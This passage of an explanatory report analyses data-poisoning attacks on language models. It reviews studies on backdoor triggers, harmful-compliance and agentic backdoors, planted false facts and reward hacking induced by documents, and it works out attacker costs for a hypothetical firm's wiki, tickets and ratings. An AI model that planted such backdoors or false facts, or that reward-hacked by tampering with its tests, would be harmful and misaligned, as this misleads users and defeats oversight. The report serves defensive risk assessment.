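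Adding genuine ratings gave little protection. With 100 poisoned ratings among 10,000 genuine ones, the false financial news still won 73% of the time. Hillel and colleagues suggest this is because the poisoned ratings all push the model in the same direction, while the genuine ones concern other matters and do little to counteract them.

The effect was much weaker when the model had to write its own answer. Asked an open question about the animal or the financial news, the poisoned model usually answered as it would have before the poisoning. In a preliminary test with 5,000 poisoned ratings out of 10,000, it gave the false answer 16% of the time. But when the model wrote code, with the original 200 poisoned ratings, 60% of its programs contained the security flaw that the attacker had promoted. Hillel and colleagues think it is easier to shift a model towards something it already does sometimes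 than to teach it something new.

They also repeated the animal experiment with direct preference optimisation, the method that Thomson Reuters used. The model chose the false claim in 11% of choices between two statements and included it in 5% of open answers. They describe these effects as comparable to those under KTO, but 11% is far below the 65% found with KTO.

The experiments provide reasonable evidence that ratings can promote insecure code, but only weak evidence that they can make a model state false facts that users didn't ask about. Hillel and colleagues did not attack a commercial service, which might limit how many ratings it accepts from one user or ignore unusual ones. The attack also can't work on systems that don't train on ratings, such as the learning loops in Microsoft's Foundry.

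### Losses between the file and the model

Somebody usually chooses which files in the knowledge base become training data, and the choice can exclude most of an archive, as it has at Thomson Reuters. If a team picks 5,000 of 100,000 documents by hand, a planted document has a 5% chance of being included on average, and a higher chance if it covers a subject that the team wants the model to learn.

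Removing duplicates limits what an attacker gains by copying. If the software keeps one copy of each document, a false page saved in 40 folders counts once. Deduplication removed none of the planted comments that Graf and colleagues studied, presumably because the pages around them differed.

The quality filters in that study rejected most pages, but not because they detected poison. Pages with their original comments passed 7.2% of the time and pages with poisoned comments passed 5.5% of the time, a difference that Graf and colleagues do not consider significant. The filters judged the language and quality of the whole page, which a false statement does not particularly affect. A company's manuals are probably better written than the average web page with comments, so similar filters would remove fewer manuals and fewer planted pages.

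How likely poisoned text is to survive rewriting depends on what the attacker planted. Graf and colleagues ran several kinds of poisoned text through software that rewrites documents into synthetic training data. It removed gibberish and repeated instructions, which some backdoor attacks depend on, but about two-thirds of the false claims survived. Rewriting is meant to preserve a page's meaning, which includes any false claims. This matters for organisations that follow Thomson's method, and probably also for AI agents that summarise what they read.

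Conversion into question-and-answer pairs loses more, because a statement is kept only if a question asks about it. Suppose a manual contains 200 statements and a model writes 20 questions, each about one of them. A planted statement then has a 10% chance of becoming a training example. Multiplying by the 5% chance that the team picks the manual gives an overall chance of 0.5%. These are illustrative averages, but they show why it is much harder to get a planted statement into the training data of a firm that fine-tunes on selected documents than of one that continues pre-training on everything.

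### The pump manufacturer's entry points

The pump manufacturer trains on all its documents. Suppose it has 800 staff who can all edit the wiki, and its 100,000 documents include 30,000 support tickets and 5,000 supplier manuals. Outsiders then wrote at least part of 35% of the documents. If a ticket averages 200 tokens, half of them written by the customer, and a manual averages 2,000, outsiders wrote 13 million of the 50 million tokens, or 26%.

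| Entry point | Who could use it | What decides whether the text reaches training |
|---|---|---|
| Wiki page | Any of the 800 staff, or someone using their account | How long the page stays up, and whether its author knows the snapshot date |
| Support ticket | Any customer | Whether the firm keeps closed tickets |
| Supplier manual | The supplier, or an intruder in its systems | Whether the firm files the manual before the snapshot |
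| AI agent's summary | Anyone whose messages the agent reads | Whether the summary repeats the claim |
| Public web page | Anyone | The firm collects none, but the developer of its open-weight model probably did |
| Rating | Any member of staff who uses the assistant | The firm does not train on ratings |

A support ticket may be the easiest of these for an outsider to get into the training data. Colleagues correct a wiki page when they notice a mistake, but nobody goes back to correct a customer's account of a broken pump. If the firm keeps closed tickets, a ticket filed at any time in the quarter will be in the next snapshot and every later one until the firm deletes it. However, the customer can't write the support agent's part of the ticket, and may attract attention by filing dozens of odd tickets.

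An employee can write an entire wiki page in the firm's style and choose its subject, but the page history records their name. Staff are also more likely to read a wiki page than an old ticket, so someone might correct a false statement about a popular pump before the snapshot.

Training on ratings would create another entry point. If the firm's assistant received 2,000 ratings a quarter, one employee could supply 10% of them by submitting about three each working day. Hillel and colleagues used the same share in their main experiments.

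## How many poisoned documents does it take to plant a backdoor?

Hillel and colleagues described the size of their attack as a share of the training data. Researchers who poisoned pre-training data used to do the same, assuming, for example, that an attacker controls 0.1% of the text. For the pump manufacturer, 0.1% is 100 documents, which one determined employee could write. The same share of Thomson's 200 billion tokens is 400,000 documents of that length.

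If an attack's success depends on the share of training documents that are poisoned, a larger training set protects the model because the attacker has to plant more documents. It gives no such protection if success depends on the number of poisoned documents.

### 250 documents at every size tested

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the two in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI developer Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (weights). Each model got about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, so the largest trained on 260 billion tokens. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the usual amount.

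That made eight combinations of model and dataset, with datasets ranging from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. The team mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset at random positions and trained each version three times, which gives 8 × 3 × 3 = 72 models.

The backdoor made a model write gibberish after the trigger. An attacker would gain little from this, but researchers can measure it in a model that has had no further training. The measure is perplexity, which is the loss from the first section, averaged over the tokens of a passage and then exponentiated:

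perplexity = exp(average of −log p)

If every token in a passage had a probability of 5%, as "six" did in the warehouse example, the average loss would be 3.0 and the perplexity would be 20, the same as for a model choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Random text has a much higher perplexity than ordinary prose.

Souly and colleagues gave each model 300 openings of ordinary documents, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the text it generated. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, because a rise that large made the text noticeably worse. For example, if the perplexity was 10 without the trigger, it had to exceed 60 with it.

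The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 or 500 on every model and dataset, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. Training the 13-billion-parameter model on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest model made no visible difference.

The threshold of 50 was chosen by eye, but results above 200 don't depend on its exact value. A bigger limitation is that the average rise in perplexity doesn't show how many of the 300 prompts produced gibberish, so it isn't an attack success rate. The team also tested only three counts of poisoned documents, so the minimum for this behaviour could be anywhere between 100 and 250.

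The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them come to 420,000 tokens.

| Training set | Tokens | Share taken up by 250 poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest in the experiment | 6 billion | 0.007% |
| Largest in the experiment | 260 billion | 0.00016% |
| Thomson's continued pre-training | 200 billion | 0.00021% |
| The pump manufacturer's snapshot | 50 million | 0.84% |

Thomson Reuters's training set falls inside the range that Souly and colleagues tested. The pump manufacturer's is far outside it, with a poisoned share 120 times the highest in the experiment. A constant count is therefore worse for Thomson Reuters, whose large volume of text might otherwise have diluted a few hundred poisoned documents, than for the pump manufacturer, which has little text.

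The experiment also doesn't show whether the number of poisoned documents or their total length matters, because they were all constructed similarly. An attacker might need 250 documents, or might need 420,000 tokens. A customer who writes 100 tokens in each support ticket would have to submit 250 tickets in the first case, which is just under three a day for a quarter, and 4,200 in the second.

### Starting from a trained model

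An organisation rarely trains a model from scratch. Souly and colleagues tested a closer case by resuming the training of Pythia-6.9B, an open model whose developers published copies saved at many points during training. The backdoor in this experiment made the model switch from English to German.

The researchers varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5% in training runs of a fixed length. Models that had seen the same number of poisoned examples switched language at similar rates, whatever the share. The researchers also took copies of Pythia from early, midway and late in its training, set the same learning rate (how far each update moves the weights) and trained all three only on poisoned examples. All three learned the backdoor equally fast. An organisation that starts from a heavily trained open-weight model probably can't count on that training to make a backdoor harder to plant.

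However, this backdoor took far more than 250 examples. Training software groups examples into batches and updates the weights once per batch. The three copies needed about four fully poisoned batches of 1,024 examples each, or around 4,100 examples.

Fewer than 4,100 poisoned examples would probably have been enough if they had been scattered across more batches. In other runs, the model needed more poisoned examples when they made up a larger share of each poisoned batch. Souly and colleagues suspect that this is because a model has to go through a certain number of separate updates containing poison.

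If they are right, a very short training run offers some protection. One Pythia batch holds about 2.1 million tokens, and the pump manufacturer's whole snapshot would fill only 24 batches. An attacker's documents could therefore contribute to at most 24 updates in one pass through the data, however many the attacker planted. The firm would lose that protection if it used smaller batches or went through the data several times, and it might well do both so that the model learns more from a small set of documents.

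### Fewer than 100 examples in fine-tuning

Far fewer poisoned examples were enough to plant a backdoor during fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which normally refuses harmful requests, on between 1,000 and 100,000 examples. Each poisoned example paired a harmful request containing the trigger with a compliant answer. For each of these, the team added an example that paired a harmful request without the trigger with a refusal. The rest of the data was harmless.

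The results appear mostly in charts, but the team also fitted an equation to them. With k poisoned examples in a dataset of n,

attack success rate ≈ 0.86 × n^(−0.86^k)

which gives these rates:

| Poisoned examples | Out of 1,000 | Out of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19% | 7% |
| 20 | 61% | 49% |
| 30 | 80% | 76% |
| 50 | 86% | 85% |

Fifty poisoned examples are 5% of the smaller dataset and 0.05% of the larger, yet the success rate is almost the same. According to the equation, an attacker needs only three or four more poisoned examples to reach the same success rate on a dataset a hundred times as large.

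The individual percentages are less reliable than the pattern. The equation can't go above 86%, but one of the Llama models, with 100 poisoned examples out of 1,000, complied with 96% of harmful requests containing the trigger. The team fitted a similar equation to its results for OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo. That equation reaches 80% success at 32 to 37 poisoned examples, but the model needed more in the experiments.

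The team fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public service to switch from English to German. The attack success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. At the largest dataset size, the team tested most poisoned-example counts in only one run. The backdoor for harmful requests took more examples on GPT-3.5-turbo than on Llama, and the team couldn't establish why because OpenAI doesn't publish how its service trains models.

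The learning rate mattered more than the amount of clean data. When Souly and colleagues cut it to a sixteenth of its original value on GPT-3.5-turbo, the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success rose from 20 to 90. The number needed is therefore near-constant only for a given behaviour and way of training. An attacker who doesn't know the organisation's training settings can't tell whether 20 examples will be enough, but can plant more to be safe.

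*The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) found a similar range for a backdoor that makes a model open its reply to a harmful request with a word of agreement. On Llama models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, the rate of such openings rose to nearly 100% as the number of poisoned examples went from 20 to 50, with a similar trend for datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples. Whether the model then gave harmful content varied much more from run to run, so the word of agreement seems easier to plant reliably than the harmful compliance that should follow.

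These counts don't apply directly to wiki pages. Fine-tuning usually computes the loss on the answer alone, so every poisoned example trains the model on exactly the behaviour the attacker wants. Continued pre-training computes it on every token, so less of the training signal goes to that behaviour. *PoisonForge* (2026), a benchmark of attacks that make a model mention a chosen name or term in one kind of task, found that computing the loss on all tokens during fine-tuning substantially reduced attack success. This may partly explain why the language switch took dozens of examples in fine-tuning and apparently far more on Pythia, but the two experiments also differed in model, batch size and learning rate.

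### When clean data strengthens a backdoor

All these results suggest that adding clean data does little to strengthen or weaken a backdoor, but *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found cases where it made the backdoor much stronger.

In their main experiment, they told a small open-weight model, Qwen3-8B, to answer only in German, and had it write lists of numbers in reply to prompts containing a particular first name. The lists contained no German. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on 5,000 of these lists, and it never answered in German. But when they added to the training data 100,000 lists written by the ordinary model for prompts with other names or none, the copy answered in German to 72% of prompts containing the name, and still answered in English when the name was absent.

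Their explanation is that every poisoned example contains both the task (continuing a list) and the name, so training can link German to either one. It links German mainly to the task, which never comes up in ordinary conversation. The clean examples contain the task without any connection to German, which leaves the name as the better predictor. Clarke and colleagues express this in a simplified formula for the share L of the German-speaking habit that the copy picks up:

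L = 1 / (1 + c/P + c/(a + qN))

P is the number of poisoned examples, N is the number of clean ones, and q measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent how strongly training resists linking the habit to the task and to the name. With 5,000 poisoned examples and the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, L is 3% without clean data. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises L to 76%. Adding unrelated clean examples (q = 0) leaves it at 3%, however many there are.

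The experiments confirmed this. When the team replaced all the clean lists with general instructions and answers, the model went back to never speaking German. Qwen3-8B still needed a minimum number of poisoned examples to learn the backdoor, about 500 when there were 100,000 clean lists. And when poisoned examples were so rare that the average batch held less than one, extra clean data weakened the backdoor again.

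The German experiment is unusual because the poisoned text never shows the behaviour, but Clarke and colleagues found the same pattern when the poisoned answers came straight from an old book on birds. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to answer a user with a particular name using 600 outdated bird names, and it then wrote like someone from the nineteenth century in about 8% of its replies to that user. When they added 20,000 modern bird names as answers to other users, the figure rose to 72%.

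A knowledge base could easily provide this kind of contrast. Old support tickets share a format, so thousands of genuine ones might help a model learn what distinguishes a few hundred poisoned ones. Nobody has shown this for plain documents, though. Clarke and colleagues used two small language models, mostly with low-rank adapters, and did not test pre-training.

### General damage and the poisoned share

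An attacker who wants to make a model worse at everything faces different arithmetic. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained pairs of models that were alike except that one had a share ε of its text corrupted. They measured the damage as the relative increase in perplexity on clean text, and found that it roughly followed

damage ≈ C × ε^a

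where C and a depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. Doubling the share multiplies the damage by 2^a. Halder and colleagues show that standard smooth theories predict a = 2, or four times the damage, but their fitted exponents were not whole numbers. Much of the paper is an attempt to explain this by the influence of rare examples.

The team compared each pair at the same total number of tokens, so the amount and the share of corrupted text rose together. Unlike the work by Souly and colleagues, the experiment therefore can't separate their effects. Still, the result fits the intuition that general damage depends on how much of the model's training is wasted or misleading. The same 250 documents take up 4,000 times as large a share of the pump manufacturer's snapshot as of Thomson's training set, so a vandal would be far more likely to do harm at the small firm, but also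 more likely to be noticed.

### Larger models

The largest model in the pre-training experiment by Souly and colleagues had 13 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Thomson started from a model with 397 billion, and the experiment can't show what happens at that size.

An earlier study, *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2024), tested whether larger models are easier to poison. Bowen, Murphy and colleagues fine-tuned 24 open-weight models, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, for five passes over 5,000 examples, of which 25 to 100 (0.5% to 2%) were poisoned. Larger models learned more from the poisoned examples when these taught them to comply with harmful requests (p = 0.001) or to express a political bias (p = 0.02). The p-value is the chance of seeing a trend at least this strong if size made no difference.

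Only the third dataset had a backdoor, which made models write insecure code in response to a cue. Larger models seemed to learn it faster too, but the trend was not statistically significant (p = 0.13). One family, Google's Gemma 2, showed the opposite trend on the first two datasets, with larger versions learning less. Bowen and colleagues suggest that its smallest version may have been unusually easy to poison. Excluding Gemma 2 made the backdoor trend significant as well, but this is weak evidence that larger models generally learn faster, because the family was excluded after seeing the results.

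Every dataset had 5,000 examples, so the experiment couldn't separate the effect of the number of poisoned examples from the effect of their share. *Thought-Transfer* (2026) has the same limitation. It reports that attacks on models trained to reason step by step succeeded more often on larger models and with a larger poisoned share. The success rate rose from 0% with clean data to over 80% when 2% of the data was poisoned. Together, these studies give some reason to expect that a larger model would need no more poisoned examples than a small one, and they offer no evidence that size protects a model.

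### Harder behaviours

Producing gibberish and switching languages are simple behaviours that models learn easily. Bowen and colleagues tested a harder one, writing insecure code. Most of the GPT models they tested did not learn it from up to 100 poisoned examples, although GPT-4o mini learned it to a moderate degree from 100. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviours need more data, and Anthropic's announcement of the study limits the finding to simple backdoors with low-stakes behaviours.

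*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that making a small model produce gibberish doesn't prove that 250 documents could make a frontier model steal data. The objection is sound, and the closest experimental test supports it.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu and colleagues trained models with up to 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, then turned them into agents that carry out tasks by running commands on a computer. They poisoned only the first stage of training. The backdoor made the agent run a command the attacker chose. The team gave the agent 32 attempts at each prompt and counted the attack as successful if at least one attempt included the command, which is a generous measure.

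With 0.1% of the text poisoned, the attack on the largest model succeeded on 92.7% of prompts when the trigger was a kind of ordinary text that might appear in a user's request. It succeeded on only 10.5% when the trigger was a rare string that the attacker had to get into the agent's input. The team also tested the rare string with much less poisoned text, and the attack succeeded on 1.4% of prompts with 2,500 poisoned documents and 0.8% with about 20 times as many. Each of these rates came from a single run, and the team attributes the lower rate with more documents to chance.

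The 2,500 documents were short, totalling about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 that reliably produced gibberish in the earlier study. The low success rate may be due to the harder behaviour, the clean training that followed, or both. Souly and colleagues measured their pre-training backdoors before any such training, and say they did not demonstrate an attack from start to finish.

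The 92.7% also may not hold for a small organisation. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, the poisoned 0.1% of the text was 100 million tokens, or roughly 500,000 of their short documents, which is twice as much text as the pump manufacturer's entire knowledge base. They didn't vary the size of the training set, so success could depend on the share of text that is poisoned, which 100 documents would match at the firm, or on the number of poisoned documents. If the number matters here as it does for gibberish, an attacker couldn't plant this backdoor through the firm's wiki.

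### From training examples to planted documents

All these counts refer to poisoned text that the model trains on. Graf and colleagues also note that a small number is enough only if the text survives collection and filtering. By their figures, an attacker who commented on random web pages would have a 0.13% chance per page of getting a comment into the training set, and would need to post about 190,000 comments to get 250 in. An attacker who chose only pages that accept comments would need about 6,300.

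The pump manufacturer doesn't filter any documents, so an employee who knows the snapshot date would only need to write 250 documents to get 250 into training. At 1,680 tokens each, they would be more than three times as long as the firm's average document, and a language model could write them in an afternoon. They would make up one in every 400 documents in the knowledge base, and the page history would list them all under the same name. If the employee didn't know the date and colleagues removed each page after a week, the employee would need to write about 3,250 pages to have 250 in the snapshot on average.

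Getting 50 backdoor examples into a firm's fine-tuning data is harder than it may sound, because each example needs the trigger in the question and the wanted behaviour in the answer. Neither a customer who files a ticket nor someone who edits a manual controls both. Even if converting a manual into training examples always kept the trigger, each planted statement would have only the 0.5% chance worked out earlier of reaching the training set, so an attacker would have to plant 10,000 statements to get 50 in.

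## Can ordinary-looking documents change what a model says is true, or how it behaves?

An attacker who plants a false fact avoids the difficulty of pairing a trigger with a behaviour. A wiki page with the wrong opening time for the canteen looks like any other wiki page, but other pages may contradict it by giving the right time.

### True and false statements in one training run

Churina and colleagues tested whether a model favours the true or the false version of a fact after training on both. They continued pre-training four Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on passages about 52 facts, mostly general knowledge. Each fact had a true answer and a plausible false one. For example, the rubber object used in hockey was a puck in the true passages and a ball in the false ones.

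To compare the two answers to a question x, they calculated a difference in log-likelihood:

ΔLL = log p(y⁺ | x) − log p(y⁻ | x)

Here p(y⁺ | x) is the probability that the model continues the question with the true answer, and p(y⁻ | x) is the same for the false answer. A positive result means the true answer is more likely. If a model gives the true answer, "puck", a probability of 60% and the false answer, "ball", 15%, the result is about 1.4. If training changes these to 20% and 40%, the result falls to about −0.7. For an answer of several tokens, the formula adds the tokens' log-probabilities. This favours short answers, since an extra token can only lower the total, but few answers in the experiment had more than one token.

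The team also let the models answer in their own words, and sorted the answers into correct, false and ambiguous.

| Share of training passages that were false | Share of answers that were false |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90% or 100% | Over 55%, up to about 64% for the largest model |

Another 25% to 35% of answers were typically ambiguous. When half the passages were false, roughly 40% of answers were therefore correct, so the models still gave the true answer more often than the false one. The paper's abstract gives a figure of over 55% whenever at least 50% of the passages were false, but the results section shows that the models reached it only when 90% were false. The 5% to 9% at the low end may include mistakes that the models would have made anyway.

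The training text contained only passages about these facts, so the percentages in the table are shares of the statements about a fact, not of the whole training set. A full run had 12,000 steps of four passages each, or about 920 passages per fact if they were evenly spread. In a real knowledge base, a fact might appear on 20 of 100,000 pages. The experiment doesn't show how well a model learns either version of a fact when the passages about it are mixed with unrelated text.

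The models kept preferring the true answer for long stretches and then switched quickly. In the run with only false passages, a shift was visible after about 1,000 steps. An abstract from the 2025 version of the work describes flips after "minimal poisoned exposure", which fits this run better than the one with 10% false passages.

The claim that poisoning left overall performance intact also needs qualifying. Scores on tests of truthfulness and alignment mostly held steady, but scores on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, fell sharply in every poisoned condition and only modestly after training without false passages. Early in training, a poisoned model could justify its false answers with coherent explanations, but after 1,000 steps its explanations became fragmented and repetitive. Proper testing would probably reveal a problem with such a model, even without questions about hockey.

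The damage also carried over to another language. When Churina and colleagues asked the same questions in Russian, the models gave fewer correct answers than before, although they were more likely to give an unclear answer than the false one.

### One token in 100,000

In *Nature Medicine*, Alber, Yang and colleagues reported a simulated attack with medical misinformation that used a much smaller dose. According to NYU Langone, the health system where the team works, they inserted false AI-written articles into the Pile, a large public collection of training text. AHRQ PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025) summarises the study.

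Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* reports that after 2,000 articles of vaccine misinformation replaced 1 million of 100 billion training tokens (0.001%), harmful content in the model's output rose by 4.8%. The team generated 150,000 medical articles in 24 hours, so producing the text was no obstacle. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* specifies that the increase was in harmful completions of adversarial prompts (prompts designed to draw out bad answers), and adds that scores on standard language benchmarks did not change.

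A rise of 4.8% is small whether it is relative or in percentage points, and it doesn't mean the model usually repeated the misinformation. The study also measured harmful content in general, while Churina and colleagues asked about particular facts. NYU Langone's account lists GPT-4 among the models the team poisoned, but this must be a mistake, because outsiders can't change GPT-4's pre-training data.

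The percentages in the two experiments are also shares of different totals. Alber and colleagues count the false text as a share of everything in the training set, and most of the Pile has nothing to do with vaccines. Suppose that 10 million of the 100 billion tokens are genuine text about vaccines, and that the false articles replace unrelated text. The false articles would then make up 1 million of 11 million tokens about vaccines, or 9%. That is close to the lowest share Churina and colleagues tested, which also had a small effect. If the Pile had only 1 million tokens of genuine text about vaccines, the share would be 50%.

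The 0.001% figure therefore depends heavily on how much unrelated text is in the training set. The same 2,000 articles, at about 500 tokens each, would make up 2% of the pump manufacturer's snapshot. They would be much easier to notice there, but their larger share would not make them less effective.

Because the benchmarks missed the poisoning, Alber and colleagues built a system that screens the model's answers. It compares medical claims with a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships such as which drugs treat which diseases. The system works with any model, and NYU Langone says it can screen answers in nearly real time on ordinary computers.

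In a simulation, the system caught 91.9% of the harmful answers. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports a precision of 81.3%, so about one flag in five was a false alarm. False alarms would be a bigger problem in normal use, where harmful answers are rare. If half the test answers were harmful, these figures imply that the system flagged about 21% of the harmless ones. At those rates, if 100 of 10,000 answers were harmful, it would catch about 92 of them and wrongly flag about 2,100 harmless ones.

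Medicine also has reference databases that experts maintain independently of any one model, but there is no such database for an individual firm's pumps. The firm could build one from its own manuals, but if an attacker had already altered the manuals, the same false statements would end up in both the model and the database used to check it.

### Why a false fact might be harder to plant than a backdoor

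In the pre-training experiments, 250 documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor however much clean text surrounded them. One explanation is that clean text had almost nothing to say about the trigger, so nothing contradicted the poisoned documents. A false fact has to compete with every true statement of the same fact. If there are F false statements and T true ones, what matters would be the false share

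s = F / (F + T)

For false statements to make up a share s of the relevant statements, an attacker would have to add F = T × s / (1 − s) of them, where T is the number of true statements. A 90% share, for example, takes nine false statements for every true one. The number needed grows with the number of true statements, but not with the amount of unrelated text.

The results from Churina and colleagues allow a rough test of this explanation. With only false passages, a shift was visible by 1,000 steps, which cover about 77 passages per fact. The full run with 10% false passages contained slightly more false passages per fact, about 92, but also about 830 true ones, and the models in that run gave the false answer only 5% to 9% of the time. The comparison isn't exact, because a visible shift may be smaller than a full reversal and the passages arrived at different points in training. Still,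 similar numbers of false passages had very different effects, as the explanation predicts.

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested competition in models that had no earlier knowledge. He trained small models from scratch on mathematics problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. He then calculated the correct solution's share of the probability:

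share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + total P of the possible wrong solutions)

A model that simply reproduced how often it had seen each solution would score 50%.

When the wrong solutions all followed one consistent false rule, the correct solutions' share was between 43.5% and 48.8%, depending on the model's size. It fell below 50% partly because the wrong solutions were slightly shorter. Among solutions of equal length, the share was between 46.7% and 49.3%, so the models had essentially no preference for correct solutions. When the errors were random, the share was 59% for the 86-million-parameter model, but smaller models still showed no preference for correct solutions.

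This difference matters for poisoning because an attacker's false pages can all agree with one another, whereas honest mistakes usually vary. If training tends to average out scattered errors, that would protect less against a coordinated falsehood. But Krestnikov found an exception in another set of problems, where a false rule affected only the first multiplication. The correct solutions there got 55.6% at the same model size, and he has no tested explanation for this.

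His models were tiny, and arithmetic differs from facts about the world. When half their passages were false, the Qwen models gave roughly 40% correct answers and 30% false ones. They had probably learned most of the facts in their original training, which made the true answers more likely.

### A 70-billion-parameter model

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) planted false facts in a much larger model, Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. They wanted to know whether developers could deliberately change what a model treats as true, for use in safety research rather than as an attack. For each of 24 false facts, they generated 40,000 documents consistent with it, mixed them with 40,000 ordinary web documents, and trained a low-rank adapter on the mixture with the same next-token loss as continued pre-training.

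The false facts ranged from invented news to obvious errors about physics. The model treated most of the plausible ones as true and applied them in tasks that looked nothing like the training documents. After training on documents that gave the standard baking temperature for cakes as 450°F instead of 350°F, it could use the wrong temperature when writing software for an oven. A poisoned service interval might likewise appear in a maintenance schedule that nobody checks against the manual.

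Challenging the model usually didn't correct its false answers. When Slocum and colleagues told it that its recent training had included something false and that it should reason from first principles, the rate of false answers fell only slightly. Arguments from a second model also left most of its answers on the plausible facts unchanged. More room to reason made little difference in a separate test of Qwen3-32B, a model that writes out its reasoning.

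Facts that contradicted basic knowledge were less stable. A model trained on a false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but could identify the error when asked to criticise a text containing it. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief* argues that measuring what a model believes is the central problem in this research, because language models have a collection of belief-like tendencies rather than clear beliefs. An organisation's model may therefore give the right answer to a test question and still use the wrong fact in its work.

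Half of the documents in these experiments were ordinary web text, but little of it would have concerned the planted fact, and the models still learned plausible false facts. In the experiment by Churina and colleagues, half of the passages stated the true version, and the false answer appeared only about 30% of the time. The experiments used different models, methods and numbers of documents, but their results fit the idea that clean text protects a fact only if it is about that fact.

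Slocum and colleagues also found that a false fact was easier to plant if the original model already considered it fairly likely. The original model's probabilities accounted for roughly 60% of the variation between facts on most measures. A model gives a low probability to statements that clash with much of its training data, so competition from that data probably explains part of this. But some false facts, including the baking temperature, took hold even though the original training data contradicted them. Text from the original training seems to give less protection than true statements in the current snapshot would.

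Churina and colleagues found larger shifts for concrete, well-known facts than for specialised or time-specific ones. If competition with earlier text were all that mattered, the well-known facts should have been harder to change. They tested only 52 facts and did not establish the cause, but the result gives reason to doubt that obscurity alone makes a fact vulnerable.

The closest test of planting facts that no training text contradicts used events that happened after the model's original training data ended. Slocum and colleagues easily planted false versions of these events. Probes, which are simple classifiers that read the model's internal activity, failed to separate any of these planted facts from true ones. However, the original model already tended to favour the false versions. The true events were surprising, such as the fall of the Assad government in Syria, and the false version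 was often that nothing had happened. The planting may therefore have been easy as much because the false versions were plausible as because no text contradicted them.

### Facts that only one firm writes down

If competition from true statements matters, facts found only in an organisation's own documents should be the easiest to falsify. Suppose the pump manufacturer gives the service interval for a discontinued pump as twelve months on three pages, and nobody else has published it. An attacker would need to add 27 pages saying eighteen months to make up 90% of the statements. For a fact that appears on 1,000 pages, the attacker would need to add 9,000. An employee who could edit all three original pages wouldn't need to add any, because the snapshot would then contain no true statements of the interval.

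Slocum and colleagues rewrote their documents to cite well-known institutions, invented ones or none at all, and found no strong effect on whether models learned the false fact. A model trained on both an official manual and a customer's ticket may therefore give the manual no extra weight for its apparent authority, unless the firm deliberately makes it count for more in training.

But it isn't enough for false statements to outnumber true ones if the model learns neither version. In experiments by Slocum and colleagues, models typically began to learn false facts somewhere between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or 1 million to 5 million tokens. That would be 2% to 10% of the pump manufacturer's snapshot. With only 30 pages about the service interval, the model might just guess.

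Repetition and rewriting could both reduce the number of documents needed. When Slocum and colleagues kept the length of training fixed but used far fewer distinct documents, repeating each one more often, the model learned the more plausible facts about as well. Rewriting of the kind Thomson Reuters used turns one page into several training texts. An organisation has good reason to do both, because it wants the model to learn facts that appear only a few times in its documents.

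If the firm's training is too light to teach the model a true interval from three pages, it probably won't teach a false one from three pages either, but then it fails at part of its purpose. If the firm trains hard enough to teach the true interval reliably, three altered pages could teach the false one just as reliably. None of these experiments used a real firm's documents, so the number of pages needed in practice is unknown.

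A learned false fact can also become noticeable because the model mentions it in answers to only distantly related questions. This happened in experiments by Slocum and colleagues when the model was trained on the false documents alone. Mixing in web text reduced the problem, as did changing how the training software handled the documents. An attacker who can only plant pages controls neither. But in the pump manufacturer's snapshot, the 30 false pages would already be mixed with about 100,000 others, so this symptom may never appear.

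### Documents that describe how an AI behaves

Ordinary-looking documents can also change how a model behaves, even when they contain no examples of the behaviour. Hu, Wright and colleagues tested this at Anthropic in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*. Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task, such as writing a program that tampers with its own tests instead of solving the problem.

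The team generated one set of documents that described Claude, Anthropic's model, as prone to reward hacking, and another that described it as never doing so. They then trained several models on one set or the other. In the largest model, the first set raised the rate of reward hacking on a range of office-style tasks from 4.7% to 9.1%, and the second lowered it to 3.5%. In a version of Claude Haiku, the first set raised the rate from 4.1% to 7.2%, and the second lowered it to 2.9%. One of the other models showed no increase after training on the first set.

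More serious behaviour, such as tampering with the tests for its code, remained rare. After only light further training, the Haiku model tried this in 0.09% of cases, compared with 0.02% for a version trained on neither set. More realistic further training reduced the rate to around zero and left only small changes in other behaviour.

The experiment used far more text than most attackers could plant. The first set had 149.9 million tokens, three times as many as the pump manufacturer's knowledge base, and the models trained on it three times. Most of the change came within the first 59 million tokens, which is still more than the knowledge base contains. Hu, Wright and colleagues call the volume a key limitation and present the work as preliminary. Their results show that descriptions can change a model's behaviour, but don't establish that a few hundred pages would be enough to do so.

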